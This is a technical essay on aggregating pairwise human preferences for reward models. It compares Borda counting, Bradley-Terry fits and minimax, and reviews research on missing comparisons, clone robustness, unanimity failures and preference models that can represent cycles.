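In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) prove that Borda counting and the Bradley-Terry fit both converge to the right order as data accumulate, under a "low-noise" condition weaker than the Bradley-Terry model. Both methods rank by average support, so they recover the right order only if the response that wins each majority comparison also has the higher average. Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees this, because a better response then does at least as well as a worse one against every third response.

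Weak stochastic transitivity doesn't guarantee that Borda or Bradley-Terry will find the best response. If the percentages in Young's example hold for a whole population, majorities rank c first, b second and a third, but Borda and the Bradley-Terry fit will choose b however many labels developers collect. Minimax will choose c once there are enough labels, but c's majorities are so narrow that this takes thousands of labels per pair.

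Rajkumar, Ghoshal and colleagues (2015), in *Ranking from Stochastic Pairwise Preferences*, make the same objection for preferences that contain cycles. They show that existing methods can fail to put a Condorcet winner first, then give other methods that do and bound the number of comparisons those methods need. Noise alone is therefore not a reason to abandon the Condorcet winner as a target, as long as developers can collect enough labels to find it.

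The choice therefore depends on how many labels each pair has. Borda's answer stabilizes with relatively few labels but may be wrong however many are collected. In a case like Young's, minimax would give a better answer with enough labels, but it may need far more than Borda to reach it. Random error will usually matter more than convergence to the wrong answer when each pair has ten or twenty labels, but less when each has thousands.

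Developers can reduce both problems by collecting labels in two stages. A Condorcet winner has more than half the support in every comparison, so its Borda score is above 50%. Developers can use a first round of labels to remove responses whose scores are clearly below 50%, with little risk of losing a Condorcet winner. They can then use the rest of the labeling budget to compare the remaining responses directly.

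In the running example, the Borda scores are 62.5% for A, 51.5% for C and 36% for B, so the first round would remove B. About 270 labels would then be enough to determine whether a majority prefers C to A, compared with about 1,500 for each of three pairs under minimax. If the 55 to 45 majority is real, this procedure picks C, as minimax does. However, C's score is close to 50%, so a developer who removed every response that scored below 50% in a small first round would sometimes remove C by chance. Keeping borderline responses for the second round is safer.

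## Whether the guarantees survive in a learned reward model

Voting rules assume a short list of candidates and a result for every pair. But a reward model learns from comparisons of a few responses, then has to score responses that nobody has judged.

Minimax needs results for every pair of responses because any missing pair could contain a response's worst defeat. For 16 responses to one prompt, that means 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, or 2,400 labels at 20 per pair. All 33,000 prompts in the InstructGPT data would require about 79 million labels. The Bradley-Terry fit can produce scores from as few as 15 pairs, as long as they link all 16 responses.

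### Missing comparisons

Suppose nobody compares A with B in the running example. In the remaining labels, B beats C by 52 to 48 and C beats A by 55 to 45. The Bradley-Terry fit matches both results exactly and ranks the responses B, C, A. It predicts that 57% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 20% do. Minimax also picks B, which now has no recorded defeat, even though B was the worst choice under both rules with complete data.

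| Missing pair | Bradley-Terry order | Minimax winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, C, B | C |
| A and B | B, C, A | B |
| B and C | C, A, B | C |
| C and A | A, B, C | A |

The two rules pick the same winner whichever pair is missing, but any of the three responses can win, depending on which pair that is.

Having few labels for a pair can also change the result. Suppose the other two pairs have 100 labels each, and A wins about 80% of the labels against B, however many there are. The Bradley-Terry fit puts A first if that pair has at least 19 labels, C first if it has 7 to 18, and B first if it has 6 or fewer. Minimax picks C in every case because it uses the shares and ignores the counts. But with so few labels, the share would be unreliable.

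A learned reward model is also trained on comparisons from other prompts. If annotators usually preferred responses like A to responses like B, the model may learn to score A above B even if no annotator compared the two directly. Its ranking then depends on which responses it treats as similar.

### The same answer many times

Developers can also have too many comparisons of one answer. If they sample six wordings of A instead of one, and annotators don't care which wording they get, the Bradley-Terry fit puts C first instead of A, because C beats A and each extra wording gives C another win. Six wordings of C would have the same effect.

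Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit has this weakness even with a penalty on large scores. Their criterion for a better method, which Halpern and colleagues set out, has two parts. If a near-copy of a response is added, the response and its near-copy should get nearly equal scores, and all other scores should barely change.

They reweight the Bradley-Terry loss. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. The weight of a response, w, is the share of that space closer to it than to any other response. They multiply the loss for responses i and j by w(i) × w(j), so responses with many similar ones nearby count for less. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies changed the standard fit's scores much more than the reweighted fit's scores.

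If A, B and C each had a third of the space, six wordings of A would share A's third, and A would come first again. But the weights also affect the ranking when there are no copies. In the running example, C overtakes A if B's share falls below about 13.5%. Developers therefore influence which response wins when they choose how to measure similarity.

The proof assumes that similar responses get similar preferences. A copy with one wrong number, as in the earlier example, could break this assumption, because the two responses may be very close in the space but get very different preferences. Reweighting also wouldn't fix minimax's own problem with paraphrases, because it doesn't change the size of a response's worst defeat.

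### When the fit overrules everyone

The proof that the Bradley-Terry fit follows the Borda order assumes that each response can have any score, regardless of the other scores. A learned reward model computes all the scores with one function, so changing one score changes others. This can violate even unanimity, which requires that a response score higher than another if every annotator prefers it. Every standard voting rule satisfies unanimity when any ranking is allowed.

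*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards, which score each response by a weighted sum of numbers called features. In practice, the features might come from a language model that stays fixed while developers fit the weights. The following example is a smaller version of the paper's counterexample, with two features measured relative to response Y.

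| Response | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Two-thirds of annotators like both qualities but give accuracy four times as much weight as detail, so they rank W, X, Z, Y. The other third want as little detail as possible and ignore accuracy, so they rank Z, Y, X, W. Both groups prefer Z to Y.

With complete data, the linear Bradley-Terry fit gives detail a weight of 0.32 and accuracy a weight of 0.22. W scores 0.86, X 0.54, Y 0, and Z −0.004, so the fit ranks Y above Z.

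The fit gives accuracy too little weight because the accurate responses, W and X, are also the detailed ones. Z and Y are the only pair in which one response is more accurate and the other more detailed, and they are so similar that the loss for that pair is about 0.69 whichever scores higher. Predicting the other comparisons well therefore reduces the total loss more than ranking Z and Y correctly.

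A linear reward with weights of 1 and 4 would have ranked Y and Z the way everyone did, and every other pair the way the majority did, but the fit produced a different ranking.

The error on Y and Z multiplies the odds of Y against Z by only 1.04, even at β = 10, where β controls how strongly training follows the reward. The error can be much larger for new responses. If the language model writes a response with one unit less detail than Y and half a unit more accuracy, everyone would prefer it to Y. But its reward is 0.21 lower than Y's, so training at β = 10 multiplies the odds of Y against it by about 8.

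Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity can fail for linear rewards fitted with any of a broad class of losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss. No rule that uses only the direction of each majority, as Copeland does, can guarantee unanimity if its output must be a linear reward. The Kemeny rule also loses this guarantee when it is restricted to rankings that a linear reward can produce.

A linear reward may also be unable to put the minimax winner first. If C's features in the running example were halfway between A's and B's, C's score would always be the average of theirs, so no linear reward could rank C above both.

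Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, the rule considers the responses that some linear reward could put there, given the places already filled and all the unanimous preferences, and picks the one with the most majority wins. The rule satisfies unanimity, and it reproduces the majorities' order whenever a linear reward can produce that order. It also ranks a response first if more than half of the annotators do.

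However, developers would need to know the majority's choice for every pair and which preferences are unanimous. Unanimity is hard to establish from a sample. If all 20 annotators in a sample agree, up to 14% of the population could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level.

### More flexible rewards and better comparisons

Making the reward function more flexible does not guarantee unanimity. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. It can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the size of their parameters.

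The proof for polynomial reward functions uses enough responses that comparisons between them fix the polynomial's shape. For degree 2, eight responses are enough. Two groups of annotators agree about only one pair, and the two responses in that pair are almost identical. The other comparisons determine the polynomial's shape, and it slopes the wrong way between these two responses, so the one both groups prefer gets the lower reward.

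Hollender and Kraiczy expect the result to extend to transformers, the type of network behind language models, but they haven't proved it. Their examples use more responses as the function becomes more flexible, so a large reward model might not fail on the few responses that annotators compare for one prompt. With only three responses and complete data, even a linear Bradley-Terry fit satisfies unanimity, unless the three lie on a straight line in feature space.

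Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that better data can solve the problem for linear rewards. A comparison between two responses has a direction in the feature space, such as "more detailed but less accurate", and a length, which is the distance between the two. Long comparisons, and those in common directions, have the most influence on the fit. The fit satisfies unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, provided that the annotators don't all have the same preferences. Covering all directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths vary.

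Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the features in the loss. In the example above, this puts Z above Y, as all annotators want, but it also puts X above W, although two-thirds of them prefer W. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fit can contradict consistent majorities even when the lengths are equal and the comparisons cover all directions evenly.

They doubt that this second failure is always a fault. If 51% of annotators want one thing and 49% another, following every majority means ignoring the 49%, and a small change in the population would reverse the result, so a developer might prefer a compromise. Violations of unanimity don't have this defense, because nobody benefits from them.

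Covering directions evenly is harder than equalising lengths because responses sampled from one model tend to differ in the same few ways. Developers might have to give unusual comparisons more weight or collect more of them.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the data as given and let each response's score differ from the linear formula. They look for the smallest total adjustment that respects every unanimous preference and every majority. If the majorities form cycles, the method drops enough majorities to break every cycle, but it never drops a unanimous preference and always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

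The adjustments exist only for responses in the data, so the linear formula alone has to score new responses. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second method that also penalises the formula for each violation. On a real dataset with separate labels for each annotator, their linear reward had 16% fewer violations than the linear Bradley-Terry fit, a useful improvement that still leaves most of the violations in place.

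### Richer representations and cycles

The features also determine which disagreements a reward model can detect. If two responses have the same features, they must get the same score, whatever annotators think of them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) argues that richer features solve this problem but create another by exposing cycles.

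A reward model's excess loss is how much higher its loss is than that of a model that knows every preference share exactly. It has two parts. The embedding loss arises when the features don't distinguish between responses that people do distinguish. The agreement cost arises when no single set of scores can match the remaining preferences.

In one example, three responses form a cycle in which each majority is two-thirds. If a single yes-or-no feature describes the responses, two of them have the same value, so the model must predict a tie between them. If a second feature separates all three, no scores can match the cycle. In both cases the best prediction is 50% for every pair, which gives an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison. This excess is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two.

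Dong and colleagues then prove a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2)P.

Here e is the average squared error in the preference shares from treating different responses as identical. P is a weighted probability that three randomly chosen responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least 50% + δ, and ℓ = log((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ)). As the features become more detailed, e cannot rise and the lower limit derived for P cannot fall.

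The bound assumes that the reward model's predictions are no more lopsided than the preference shares it can detect. The Bradley-Terry fit doesn't always meet this condition when there is a cycle. In the running example, 52% of annotators prefer B to C, so the prediction for that pair must be between 48% and 52%. The fit predicts 39.5%.

Without this assumption, richer features can't increase the lowest achievable excess loss, even if they reveal a cycle, because a reward model with more information can always reproduce the scores of one with less.

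Dong and colleagues tested their theory on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. As they used more feature dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. If each added dimension only added information, the best possible fit could not have got worse, so the later rise in total loss probably comes from how they fitted the scores.

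The rising agreement cost isn't evidence of majority cycles either, because even preferences with a clear order can fail to fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Learning the pairwise preferences

The preference models in Nash learning often take both responses as a single input. Comparing every pair among 16 responses then requires at least 120 runs of the model, and the prediction can depend on which response comes first.

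Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their General Preference Model. It reads each response once and represents it as a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each response is a point (x, y) on a plane, and the score for response i over response j is

s(i, j) = x(i) y(j) − y(i) x(j).

The predicted share of people who prefer i to j is σ(s(i, j)), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of s, so their order can't affect the prediction. If every point has y = 1, s(i, j) becomes x(i) − x(j), as in the Bradley-Terry model.

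Points spread around the centre can represent a cycle, because each response beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. In the running example, the formula gives the correct share for all three pairs with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1.39) and C at (−0.06, −0.20). With enough pairs of numbers per response, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model and a Bradley-Terry reward model on four cyclic datasets of 216 to 363 examples each. They built the datasets from UltraFeedback, which rates responses for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. They created the cycles by switching the criterion between comparisons, for instance preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted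 50% to 63%.

The Bradley-Terry result is better than it looks, because a single ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, or 67%. The test pairs came from the same datasets Zhang and colleagues used for training. The experiment shows that the model can represent cycles, but not that it can recognise them in new prompts or that human majorities often form cycles.

The model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

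| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model, smallest version | Best of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 74.9% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.9% |

Each RewardBench question compares two responses, so these gains can't come from handling cycles. The extra numbers may make the model easier to train or more flexible. The gain was also much smaller with the larger base model, so there is less reason to expect one in the biggest reward models.

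Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, training with the General Preference Model gave higher win rates than training with Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons. When the win rates were adjusted for length, however, they were lower in 10 of the 12. In one case, the responses were 65% longer than those from Bradley-Terry training. The extra wins may therefore be due more to longer responses than to a better model of what people want.

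### Running minimax on predictions

A pairwise model makes minimax practical. Developers could sample 16 responses to a prompt, predict the results of all 120 pairwise comparisons, and pick the response whose worst predicted defeat is smallest. With the General Preference Model, the predictions take 16 runs of the model and some simple arithmetic. Developers could show the winner to the user or use it as an example for further training.

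A response's worst predicted defeat is the most extreme of 15 predictions, so it is often the one with the largest error. Suppose one response truly beats each of the others by 55 to 45, a margin of 10 percentage points, and the predicted margins have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. This response will be undefeated in the predictions only about 7% of the time, and its worst predicted result will on average be a defeat by 7 points.

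The response could still win, because errors also make its rivals' worst defeats look larger. But its average margin, which determines its Borda score, would typically be wrong by less than 3 points, because averaging cancels out much of the error. Taking the worst result tends to select a margin that error has made look worse than it is.

In the running example, one wrong prediction can change the minimax winner. If the model overestimates B's support against C by 4 points, A wins instead of C, just as it does when four annotators misreport their preferences. The same error only increases A's lead in the Borda order.

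Some errors would affect both rules. If a preference model overrates confident answers, it will favour them in every comparison, and neither averaging nor collecting more predictions from the same model will help.

Developers could reduce the risk by having people check only the predicted defeats that decide the winner. With 16 responses, they might label a handful of pairs instead of 120. But if the deciding defeats were as close as A's and C's, each pair would still need about 1,500 labels.
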